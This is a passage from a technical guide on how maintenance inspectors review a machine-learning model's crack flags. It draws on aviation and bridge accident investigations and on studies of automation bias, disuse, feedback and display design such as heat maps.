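The following cases show how experienced organizations failed to act on evidence of a crack. None involved machine learning, so a shop can't use them to estimate how often its inspectors will reject a model's flags.

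On 6 July 1996, the left engine of Delta Air Lines flight 1288, an MD-88, broke apart as the aircraft began its takeoff roll at Pensacola, Florida. Debris from the fan hub, which holds the engine's front blades, tore into the cabin and killed two passengers. Nine months earlier, Delta had inspected the hub with fluorescent penetrant, a dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The NTSB determined that the inspection process had failed to find a detectable fatigue crack.

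The inspector told investigators that he approached every part as if it had a crack. But he could not recall ever finding one on this type of hub, and his supervisor did not know of any that Delta had found. So every indication he had followed up on these hubs had turned out to be false. The board concluded that a low expectation of finding a crack might have led him to overlook an indication or play down its significance.

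Investigators could not establish that the inspector ever saw an indication of the crack. Dirt or water could have kept the dye out of the crack, or someone could have rubbed the dye off while turning the hub by hand. The inspector could have lost his place after stopping to check another mark, or noticed the crack and forgotten to return to it. The board found no single reason for the miss, so the accident fits the low-prevalence effect but doesn't demonstrate it.

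In February 2018, a fan blade broke on United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777, over the Pacific. Large parts of the engine's covering came off, but the crew landed safely in Honolulu. Pratt & Whitney had inspected the hollow blade in 2010 and 2015 by thermal acoustic imaging. This method vibrates a painted blade so that the sides of any crack rub together and warm up. A thermal camera records the heat, and a computer processes the images for the inspector.

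The 2010 images showed a small indication where the crack later grew, and the 2015 images showed a larger one in the same place. The inspectors noticed the indication both times, but they attributed it to a paint defect and passed the blade. Comparing the two sets of images might have corrected this misjudgment, since a paint defect is unlikely to reappear larger in exactly the same place years later.

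The inspectors often saw false indications caused by afternoon sun through the windows or by the body heat of colleagues who came into the air-conditioned room to cool off. When the inspectors rejected a blade, the engineers never told them whether it was actually cracked. Each inspector had about 40 hours of on-the-job training, compared with 40 hours in a classroom and at least 1,200 hours of practice for an established method such as eddy current. The company offered a course but kept both inspectors away from it so that they could clear a backlog. The NTSB blamed the error on the lack of formal training and listed the lack of feedback as a contributing factor.

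Another blade of the same type broke on United flight 328 near Denver in February 2021. This case is even closer to the review of a model's flags, because the imaging software had identified two faint indications in 2016. The inspector labelled them "extraneous", attributing them to camera noise or loose grit. The procedure required scanning the blade again or sending the images to a team, but the NTSB found no record of either.

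After the 2018 failure, Pratt & Whitney had also reexamined the images of this blade. The reviewers had reason to be suspicious because they knew a colleague had recently passed a cracked blade by mistake, but they still accepted the 2016 interpretation. Greater alertness was evidently not enough to distinguish such faint marks from noise. After the 2021 failure, the company added ultrasonic testing, which can detect smaller cracks.

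On 11 May 2021, a contractor's inspector found a gaping crack in a steel girder of the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 at Memphis, and called 911. The authorities closed the bridge within hours. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) puts the closure at three months and the repairs at roughly $10 million. WJE's *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021) located the fracture at a welded joint in one of the tension members that support the arch.

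ARDOT, the Arkansas transportation department, confirmed three days later that a drone video from May 2019 showed the crack. A photograph taken from a kayak in 2016 also showed it. The drone crew had been inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below, according to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process for past two years*. Nobody was responsible for finding the crack in the images.

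The inspector responsible for that part of the bridge had missed the fracture repeatedly. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* describes a department report that held him directly responsible for that part in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. The department dismissed him. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports his claim that safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the fracture. If he never got close enough to see it, neither poor vigilance nor the rarity of defects explains why he missed it.

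A model that processed all the drone footage might have flagged the crack, whatever the flight was for. Someone would still have had to receive the flag and be responsible for that part of the bridge.

### Shorter sessions and rotation

Shorter sessions are meant to reduce the vigilance decrement, though they don't change how rare real flags are. Mackworth found that a half-hour break restored detection, so half-hour sessions are a reasonable starting point even without good evidence from maintenance. In the example, the inspector would need two sessions at the higher threshold and seven at the lower one.

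Breaks also carry a risk, because inspectors may resume in the wrong place. The NTSB notes that airframe inspectors have missed defects this way after stopping to move equipment, and it suggested placing plastic markers in the holes already checked. Keeping track is easier with images, since software can record which ones the inspector has opened and return to the next one after a break.

One inspector may skip the same area of a structure every year, and an inspector rotated in from another structure might notice what the last one missed. The Evening Times' *Bridge crack study concluded* reports that Arkansas now requires bridge inspectors to rotate at least every other year, though nobody has yet shown that the rule improves detection. The new inspector also knows the bridge less well and will encounter defects just as rarely. Rotation also requires enough qualified people. Pratt & Whitney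 had only two inspectors for thermal acoustic imaging, and the one on the first shift had trained the one on the second.

Before changing the threshold or the rota, a shop should look for false indications it can prevent. Pratt & Whitney eventually tinted the windows, put up screens, improved the air conditioning and installed lights to warn workers when a scan was under way. Changes like these remove false indications without making the system less sensitive to cracks.

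### A second threshold for critical zones

A shop can also use the lower threshold only where a missed crack would be most dangerous. Suppose these critical zones make up 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the example and contain 10 of the 20 defects. With the lower threshold there and the higher one elsewhere, the model flags 94% of the defects and raises about 666 flags, which take 67 minutes to review. The shop finds more defects this way than with the higher threshold everywhere, as long as w stays below about 9%. Nearly 5% of the flags in the critical zones are real, so inspectors have good reason to take them seriously.

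The benefit depends on where the defects are. If the critical zones contain only two of the 20, the model flags 91% of all defects, barely more than before, and only 1% of its flags in those zones are real. The shop may still want the second threshold, because the extra detection comes where a crack could destroy an engine. It should then tell inspectors that most flags there will be false and that they must not dismiss one without a closer look. (These figures are illustrative too.)

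There seems to be no published test of this arrangement with a machine-learning model, but Pratt & Whitney did something similar when it added ultrasonic testing of three high-risk areas on each blade. By January 2023, the new inspection had produced indications in 102 blades. The company cut up the 15 it considered most likely to be cracked and confirmed cracks in nine. Inspections in the years before had found eight cracked blades in total. The more sensitive method clearly found cracks that would otherwise have stayed in service, but even among the 15 blades considered most likely to be cracked, six had false indications. The other 87 had not been cut up to check theirs.

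### Planted defects with feedback

Adding images with known defects to an inspector's work raises the share of flags that are true, and immediate feedback shows the inspector which of those defects they missed. At the lower threshold in the example, about 52 planted defects would bring that share back up from 1% to 3.5%. Reviewing them would take about five minutes, plus the time for feedback.

Wolfe and colleagues tried a version of this in their 2007 luggage experiments. Short bursts of images with many weapons and full feedback helped people keep finding weapons in the long stretches that followed, when weapons were rare and there was no feedback. This is the best evidence that the method can counter the low-prevalence effect, but it comes from a laboratory.

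The closest evidence from NDT is a small experiment by Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*. They scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld with three real fatigue cracks, extracted the crack signals and inserted them at random places in clean ultrasonic images. They also varied the signal strength to imitate cracks of other sizes. Trainees on an advanced inspection course marked the cracks they saw in sets of 150 images, many of which had no cracks. Half of the trainees were shown their hits, misses and false calls after each image.

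All but one of the trainees who got feedback improved markedly. The exception got better at finding small cracks but kept missing some large ones, so the crack size they could detect reliably did not improve. Virkkunen and colleagues contrast the general improvement with earlier evidence that ordinary work experience does not make inspectors more reliable.

The experiment can't show that feedback caused the improvement. It started with nine trainees, and the researchers excluded one who had made 1,290 false calls. The four with feedback completed three or four full sets each, while three of the four without it completed only one, so the feedback group also had far more practice. The experiment also didn't test whether trainees stayed alert when defects were as rare as they are in service.

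Planted defects can also fail in ordinary use. If they are all obvious, inspectors may learn to recognize the planted images and treat the rest as before. A shop should include faint marks like the ones that the United inspectors attributed to paint and grit, as well as some large cracks. It also needs a reliable way to keep planted defects out of the maintenance record, so that nobody scraps a good blade or, worse, dismisses a real crack as a test. (The same images can be used to measure r and w, which a later section covers.)

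Inspectors need feedback on real flags as well. When an engineer cuts up a rejected blade or checks it with another method, the inspector who rejected it should hear the result. This takes little effort and helps inspectors decide which faint marks to pursue. But this feedback doesn't cover the blades they wrongly passed, so a shop needs planted defects too.

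## Why inspectors accept the model's errors, and what reduces it

Even when defects are common and sessions are short, an inspector can err by taking the model's output as the answer (automation bias, which lowers r) or by overruling it when it is right (disuse, which raises w). The most detailed experiment on them in NDT found both errors, often in the same people.

### Checking a report from an automated aid

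In some eddy-current work, software lists the indications it has found, and an inspector checks the list and signs it. Bertović gave 70 NDT trainees a simplified version of this task. Each received seven images of welds and a report with the position and size of the indications it listed. The report supposedly came from an automated aid, but she had written it herself. It left out three of the welds' 36 defects, gave the wrong size for two and listed two indications that did not exist.

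The trainees had half an hour of instruction and practised on up to five indications. They checked a size by typing the value of the indication's brightest pixel into a spreadsheet, which returned a cut-off, and then measuring the connected pixels that passed it. Two trainees got almost every size wrong, so Bertović excluded them and analysed the other 68.

On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two sizing errors and 1.07 of the two false alarms, for a total of 3.8 of the seven errors (54%). Every trainee accepted at least one error, and only 11 accepted exactly one.

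Bertović told half the trainees that the aid's results were almost always correct, and the other half that they were not always correct. Afterwards, the two groups gave the aid similar ratings. She took this to mean that the message had not worked, and did not compare how many of the aid's errors each group accepted. The messages were also much alike, and the first error always came within the first two images. The experiment suggests that a sentence of reassurance has little effect, but it doesn't show whether a tool's reputation matters over months of use.

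Screen recordings show that only 39% of 44 trainees measured all 36 indications, although the instructions told them to measure every one. Trainees who accepted more than one of the aid's misses had zoomed in on fewer indications and measured fewer. Those who accepted more than one wrong size or false alarm had also zoomed in on fewer, but had not clearly measured fewer.

The link between checking and misses partly reflects how checking was measured, because a trainee who never noticed a missing indication could not have zoomed in on it. Thorough checking also did not guarantee complete reporting. Seventeen of the 44 trainees measured all 36 indications, but only eight of the 68 reported all of them. If the recordings are accurate, at least nine trainees measured a real indication but did not report it.

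### What the check gained and lost

The table compares the aid's report with the trainees' average result.

| | Aid's report | After the trainees' check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indications found (of 36) | 33 | 33.9 |
| Share of all indications found | 92% | 94% |
| Sizes correct, as a share of indications found | 94% | 86% |
| Indications found and correctly sized (of 36) | 31 | 29.1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.5 |

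Bertović gives the trainees' averages as 95% for detection and 87% for sizing in one place, and as 94% and 86% in another. The error counts match the second pair. The sizing percentages cover only the indications the aid or the trainees found, so the two sizing rows use different denominators. The check improved detection and made sizing worse by either measure.

The trainees found an average of 1.25 of the three indications that the aid had missed, so r was about 0.42. They rejected only about 1% of the indications that it had correctly reported, so w was about 0.01. If a model misses 8% of defects, review with that w raises detection when r is above about 0.1, and the trainees' r was well above that.

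When sizing cracks, however, the trainees introduced more errors than they corrected. They corrected about one of the aid's two wrong sizes but changed about three of its 31 correct sizes to wrong ones, and 71% of them made at least one such change. These errors could matter as much as missed cracks, because an inspector who underestimates a crack's size may return the part to service.

The experiment had no group working without the aid, so nobody knows how many of the three omitted indications the trainees would have found alone. Weak evidence suggests they would have found more than they did with the aid. In Bertović's other experiments, people with similar training who evaluated ultrasonic images alone missed about one important indication in 37. But those experiments used a different method and different images, and the three indications omitted here may have been unusually faint.

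The trainees were also beginners at this task, which took up to two hours, and the aid made many errors early on. With a more accurate aid, they might have accepted a larger share of its errors, though there would have been fewer to accept.

### Aircraft and bridges

Two studies come closer to the tools that maintenance organizations are now buying. *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023) describes a process, developed during a project at Boeing, in which a small drone photographs the outside of an aircraft, a computer vision model marks possible damage and a mechanic reviews the images. Mighty also tested how the model's output influenced inspectors, and recommended steps to keep accuracy as high as in the current human-only process. That is a sensible minimum for a tool bought mainly to save time and keep mechanics off the wings. The tests of the model's influence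 covered only two inspections, so they provide little evidence of how often mechanics elsewhere would accept a model's errors.

*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024, University of Iowa) describes a simulated drone inspection of a bridge that people carried out either with an AI aid that was 80% accurate or with no aid. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and took biometric measurements. They report that vigilance, mental effort, gaze and scanning efficiency could all influence performance, and they describe the gaze patterns associated with a higher chance of missing something, separately for work with and without the AI.

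Inspectors who search well alone may therefore need to learn to search differently when flags are on the screen. However, how people behave with an aid that is wrong one time in five is a poor guide to how they behave with a more accurate one, and missing a crack in a simulation has no real consequences.

### Evidence from medical imaging

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because working professionals read cases with known outcomes. In the 2004 experiment described earlier, film readers using software that marks suspicious areas found fewer of the cancers the software missed than readers without it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had planned to test only readers with the software (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). These 20 readers found just 52% of the cancers on average, so the researchers gave the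 same cases to 19 other readers without the software to see whether the cases were simply difficult.

The researchers therefore couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Radiologists were the most qualified readers, so any difference in skill would probably have favoured the group with the software, which did worse.

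The 20 readers had also used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and Alberdi and colleagues chose the cases so that readers would not easily notice the change. A maintenance shop could create the same situation by accident if a new camera or a software update made a familiar model worse.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarized in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

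| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong often, 30% of the time. Even so, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

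*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases.

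Each group had too few readers to establish that experience gives full protection. Bertović also cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which more experienced pilots relied more on automated cues. A shop therefore can't assume that its senior inspectors are safe from this error.

### How people come to follow a wrong answer

In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults. People followed wrong diagnoses for different reasons. Some did not call up all the readings that would have exposed the error. Some saw readings that conflicted with the diagnosis and decided to believe the aid anyway. Others called up the readings but paid too little attention to notice the conflict.

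Inspectors can accept a false flag in different ways. One might never enlarge the flagged area. Another might enlarge it, see an ordinary scratch, and decide that the software must know better. A third might measure the scratch but write "crack" out of habit. Requiring inspectors to enlarge every flag would help only the first.

Misses often begin earlier, because the flags influence where inspectors look. People also trust automation more than they should when its output is hard to verify, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). An inspector can verify a flag by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to confirm that the model missed nothing. Inspectors will therefore probably check for missing flags less often than for false ones.

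People may also doubt their own judgement when the AI disagrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. So an inspector who becomes surer of a finding after seeing the AI flag it may have no new evidence from the image, and a shop shouldn't count that confidence as a second confirmation.

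Inspectors might defer more to a tool that recommends what to do with a part than to one that only draws a box. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots handled icing on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and their performance fell further if the aid also recommended a response. But in the spacecraft simulation, people deferred to the aid whether it only diagnosed a fault or also chose and carried out the repair. A shop considering a tool that suggests dispositions has reason to test the suggestions, but not enough evidence to rule them out.

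### Why a better model can make this worse

People check less when an aid is usually right. In one experiment that Bertović cites, participants detected fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. In another, people relied too much on an aid whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, so the evidence on the effect of reliability is mixed. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, students with an aid noticed 59% of the events that it failed to report, while those without one noticed 97%.

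Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people's trust more strongly than a run of correct results. A single bad error might therefore undo months of growing trust, but only if people notice it. When a model misses a crack and the inspector misses it too, the inspector has no reason to trust the model less.

Inspectors do notice false flags, because they have to deal with each one. They may therefore come to trust the model too little when it flags a defect and too much when it flags nothing. This is an inference from the experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it in maintenance. If it is right, a shop could see r fall and w rise at the same time.

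### Rejecting correct results

Disuse can be very common. Bertović cites experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which 67% to 84% of participants underused an aid for detecting military targets. In a later experiment by members of the same group, the figure was 55% to 84%. People tended to fall back on their own judgement after seeing the aid fail, especially if it had failed on something easy.

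Image models can make errors that no inspector would make. A model that finds hairline cracks too faint for most people to see may also mark a shadow as corrosion. An inspector who sees that mistake is likely to underrate the model, even though its ability to find faint cracks is the main reason for having it. High expectations can make this worse. In another experiment by Dzindolet's group, people who had heard that an aid was nearly perfect were more likely to notice its obvious errors and became less willing to rely on it.

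Inspectors can reject an aid's correct output without distrusting it. Bertović thinks her trainees probably changed correct sizes to wrong ones because they misapplied the measuring rule or used the cut-off for another indication. Trainees who rated themselves above the aid were no more likely to make such changes. A shop that finds many altered sizes should therefore first check whether its inspectors measure the same way as the model, since training them to trust the software won't correct measuring or data-entry errors.

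The same inspector can also show both deference and disuse. In the eddy-current experiment, 60% of the trainees both accepted two or more of the aid's errors and wrongly overrode at least one correct result. The number of errors that trainees accepted was almost uncorrelated with the number they introduced (correlation coefficient −0.09). A general warning to trust the model less could therefore increase disuse without reducing deference.

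A warning that helps inspectors catch more of the model's errors can still reduce the number of cracks found, because it can also lead them to reject more correct flags. Suppose a model flags 900 of 1,000 cracks, and a campaign for more scepticism raises the recovery share from 0.30 to 0.40 and w, the share of correct flags that inspectors reject, from 0.05 to 0.07. Inspectors then find 10 more of the cracks the model missed but reject 18 more of its correct flags, so they detect eight fewer cracks overall. A statement by several radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns about both over-reliance and its opposite, which it calls algorithmic aversion.

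Feedback on the aid's actual performance is the best-supported remedy for disuse. Bertović reports that combining several kinds of feedback reduced disuse in Dzindolet's experiments. She also cites evidence that people rely on an aid more appropriately when they know why it might err. For example, inspectors who know that a model confuses deposits with pitting can question its pitting flags and still take its crack flags seriously.

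### Deciding before seeing the flags

Having inspectors record an answer before they see the model's flags keeps the flags from influencing their search, but it may not stop them from deferring to the model afterwards. In the mammography study, residents rated each image before seeing the AI's assessment, and some still changed their ratings because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

Telling inspectors to look before they see the model's output is also weaker than using a system that makes them do so. Following the trial procedure, Alberdi and colleagues told readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. But readers noted their findings on a printout that already showed the software's marks, and nothing made them commit to an answer first. The readers with the software still found fewer cancers than those without it. The sleep study described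 earlier favoured deciding first, though its comparison was weak.

There seems to be no published trial of this remedy with NDT inspectors, but it is still worth using where a missed crack would be serious. A shop can also use the saved first answers to count how often inspectors change an answer and in which direction. If an inspector withdraws a reported crack that the model did not flag, the software could send the case to a second person, which would take little time if these changes are rare.

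### Showing real failures in training

Two studies cited by Bertović found that telling people an aid can fail doesn't do enough to make them check it, and that letting them experience failures works better. In the earlier experiments on the spacecraft task, by Bahner and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, especially if they had never seen it fail. Only a minority of those who had checked all the necessary information followed the wrong diagnosis.

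Failure training therefore has better support than most of the other remedies, but the evidence comes from laboratory simulations. It is unclear how long the effect would last in a job where the model is right nearly every day. The planted defects described in the previous section could renew the effect if the shop removes the model's flag from some of them, because otherwise inspectors would learn that the model finds everything.

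The training also needs to include both the model's errors and its correct flags. If the instructor shows only the model's worst mistakes, inspectors may stop trusting its correct flags. A course could include the defect types the model tends to miss, typical false flags, and correct flags on damage so faint that most inspectors would have dismissed it.

### Accountability, pay and attitudes

Making people answerable for their decisions is the easiest remedy for managers to adopt, but the evidence that it works for professionals is weak. Bertović describes research by Mosier and colleagues in which accountability changed how students used an automated aid but had no such effect on professional pilots. The researchers suggested that people who become pilots already feel accountable. The same is probably true of inspectors who sign for airworthy parts, so requiring another signature may have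 little effect.

Accountability could even make inspectors defer more to the model. An inspector who expects blame for overruling the model, but none for agreeing with it, has a good reason to agree. A shop should at least let its inspectors reject a flag, or report a crack the model missed, without having to justify the delay to a production manager.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people recruited online checked AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Some could earn a bonus for good performance, but this did not help consistently. Attitudes mattered more. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey at least a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

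In the eddy-current experiment, trainees who were less inclined to take risks accepted more of the aid's wrong sizes and false alarms (an average of 2.4 out of four, compared with 1.7 for the others). They did not accept more of its misses, and the questionnaire was not very reliable, so these results do not justify choosing inspectors by personality. Bertović more usefully concludes that inspectors should be encouraged to speak openly when what they see conflicts with the aid.

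### Forced checks and enough time

Among the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, putting more effort into checking the AI's advice made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations from the AI often did not have this effect (see the next section). A written procedure may not produce that effort, since most of the recorded trainees skipped measurements that their procedure required. Software can be stricter, for example by keeping an image open until the inspector has viewed every zone at full magnification, but a tired inspector can still scroll through every zone without taking much in.

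A forced check can also lead people to accept more errors if it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants.

Inspection software often makes it easier to agree with the model than to disagree. If the model has flagged nothing, the inspector can accept that with one click, but reporting a crack means marking it, measuring it and writing it up. A shop could reduce the difference by requiring a recorded answer for each zone of an unflagged image and by making new findings quick to enter. It could also deliberately make flags harder to reject. If inspectors must check a flag with a second method before rejecting it, they will probably reject fewer correct flags, but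 the shop would have to do more tests.

Size estimates need a different rule. Asking every inspector to remeasure everything would have been risky in the eddy-current experiment, where the trainees introduced more sizing errors than they corrected. Inspectors could instead change the model's size estimate only after two separate measurements agree. This rule is untested, and an inspector who uses the wrong cut-off might repeat the mistake. A second person should therefore take one of the two measurements if the change would bring a part back within limits.

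All these checks take time. Romeo and Conti note that earlier reviews linked time pressure to more automation bias, and Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. These findings support giving inspectors enough time, but they don't show how much is enough, and no maintenance study appears to have varied the time allowed. Bertović told her trainees that she was studying efficiency, which she defined as both the quality of the results and the time taken. That may have encouraged some of them to skip measurements. A company that introduces a model to halve inspection time also signals to its inspectors that speed matters.

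A shop can calculate whether its schedule gives inspectors enough time for the search it expects of them. Suppose an inspector has 400 images to review and needs 20 seconds to search each one without the model's help. The search takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the model raises 30 flags and each takes a minute to judge, the whole job takes about 2 hours and 43 minutes. A 90-minute schedule would leave nine seconds per image for searching after the inspector has judged the flags.

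## Designing what the inspector sees

Neither more time nor a better display will help an inspector find a crack that the camera didn't record. A shop should therefore find out what its images can show before it compares ways to display the model's output, such as boxes, scores and heat maps.

### What no display can repair

A crack can be missing from the data because the camera pointed the wrong way, a deposit covered the crack, or the crack was too fine for the camera. Suppose a camera records 2,000 pixels across an area 40 mm wide, so each pixel covers 0.02 mm. A crack 0.005 mm wide would fill a quarter of a pixel's width. Even if the crack were black, it would darken those pixels by only about 25%, and a little blur would weaken it further. Enlarging the image on the screen would add no detail, but halving the camera's distance would double the crack's share of each pixel.

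Sometimes there is no image at all. If the images cover a share C of the places where defects occur, the shop finds C × D of the defects, where D is the detection rate after review. In an earlier example, a good reviewer raised D from 0.90 to 0.915, or 15 more cracks in 1,000. If the images cover only 95% of the places where cracks occur, the shop loses about 46 of the 915. (All these figures are illustrative.)

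A display can show inspectors where images are missing or poor. A coverage map is a drawing of the part that marks the areas photographed from a usable angle and distance. Image-quality warnings flag blur, glare or poor light. An area the software couldn't check should look different from one it checked and passed, because otherwise an unmarked image can mean either.

The camera may also have covered an area that the inspector never looked at. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) describes a tool that maps where inspectors look on a bridge and which areas they revisit. In a comparison of two people, one spread their attention broadly and recorded 13 defects. The other concentrated on particular areas, went back to them more often and recorded 18. According to the paper, the difference should not be attributed to search alone,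 because the second person also scored higher on a test of spatial ability. Even so, an inspector can look everywhere and still miss a lot, so a shop can use a gaze map to find areas nobody looked at, but not to prove that someone inspected the rest properly.

Inspectors also need the raw data. A thick outline or a patch of colour can hide a hairline crack, so they should be able to switch off all marks with one key. In ultrasonic and eddy-current work, they need the unfiltered signal in case a filter has removed a weak echo.

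Finally, inspectors need the right to examine the part again, which is of little use if the review takes place in another city after mechanics have closed the engine. A shop could have someone check the coverage map and quality warnings while the probe is still inside the engine, when another picture takes only a minute or two.

### What each kind of output does to attention

The table compares six common forms of output. Most entries are inferences from how the display works, since experiments have tested only some of them.

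| Output | Effect inside the marked area | Effect on the rest of the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no box | Draws the eye, but equally to strong and weak flags | Looks cleared, even where the score was just below the threshold |
| Graded highlighting | Draws the eye more strongly where the score is higher | Keeps weak suspicions visible, but a crack with a score near zero stands out least |
| Confidence score for the whole image | Marks no area, so the inspector has to search | A reassuring score may shorten the search |
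| Heat map | Draws the eye to the brightest patch, which may lie beside the defect | Dark areas look irrelevant |
| Reference image | Lets the inspector compare the spot with a sound part | Encourages comparison of the whole part |
| Measurement | Draws the eye to the end points and the limit | Gives no help with the search |

A box around part of an image doesn't show how confident the classifier was. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tested a display that makes each region stand out more or less according to the classifier's confidence. They meant it for tasks such as reading satellite and medical images, where they say experts typically reject boxes. In experiments with synthetic and natural images, people and the classifier together performed better with this graded highlighting than with boxes.

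Graded marks may help people decide where to look but not how far to trust the model once they are looking. That could explain why two of the dot experiments described earlier seem to conflict with these results. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence made no detectable difference in those two, but participants judged the image as a whole and had nothing to search for. Neither set of experiments used NDT inspectors, so a shop that wants graded highlighting should test it against boxes on its own images and separately count the cracks inspectors find in unhighlighted areas.

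The screen should show each measurement's uncertainty and the two points the software measured between. Suppose the software measures a notch at 0.45 mm, the limit is 0.50 mm, and the software's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 mm. There is roughly a one in four chance that the notch is over the limit, but an inspector who sees only "0.45 mm, accept" wouldn't know that. Seeing the two points lets the inspector check whether the software chose the right ones.

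Reference images work best when sound parts all look alike. Used turbine blades vary in appearance because of harmless stains and wear, so the best reference may be an image of the same blade from its last inspection.

### Heat maps in a Siemens factory

The strongest evidence for any of these displays in industrial inspection comes from a randomized experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 and, as is usual at Siemens, a reference image of a faultless board. About half also saw a heat map of where the suspected defect was. The analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers, leaving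 out six who didn't finish in time and two who approved every board.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two rates, the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved.

| Result | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct AI results that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | n/a |
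| Wrong AI results that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | n/a |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | n/a |

The gain in balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0, and it took no extra time.

The AI's rates imply that it missed two defective boards and wrongly flagged three sound ones. Workers therefore had just five AI errors to catch, and those with only the score already caught most of them. The heat map helped the average worker catch about half an error more, but it reduced disuse more. The published averages imply that workers with only the score rejected 17% to 19% of the AI's correct flags, compared with about 7% for those who also had the heat map.

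Even with heat maps, workers found no more defects than the AI did alone. They caught nearly all the defects it missed, but they also rejected about two of its 26 correct flags, which offset the gain. They beat the AI on balanced accuracy because they rejected its false flags.

These results don't show that a maintenance shop should replace boxes with heat maps, because the comparison group was given a number but no location. A plain box might have helped just as much. People recruited online gained 6.3 points on the same task, almost as much as the factory workers, which suggests that the map helped mainly by showing people where to look. The test also had far more defects than a normal day at the factory, with one board in seven defective.

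The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without them, so the whole gain came from fewer false calls. Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7% for those without. This would be consistent with a coloured patch making a wrong answer look more convincing, but the paper gives no significance test for the difference.

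Other research on heat maps is less favourable. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared such maps with giving no explanation. Of these, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a harm and 70% no effect (many reported more than one). The maps seldom helped in tasks where people judged the image itself, including when those people were medical experts or specialists looking for mines in sonar images. People tended to assume that the AI was right when its map highlighted something sensible. In one study, chess players also missed important features that the map did not highlight.

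Müller concludes that such heat maps are useful mainly for showing inspectors where to look. The Siemens result fits this, since a missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot. A heat map does little to help an inspector tell whether a faint line is a crack or a scratch.

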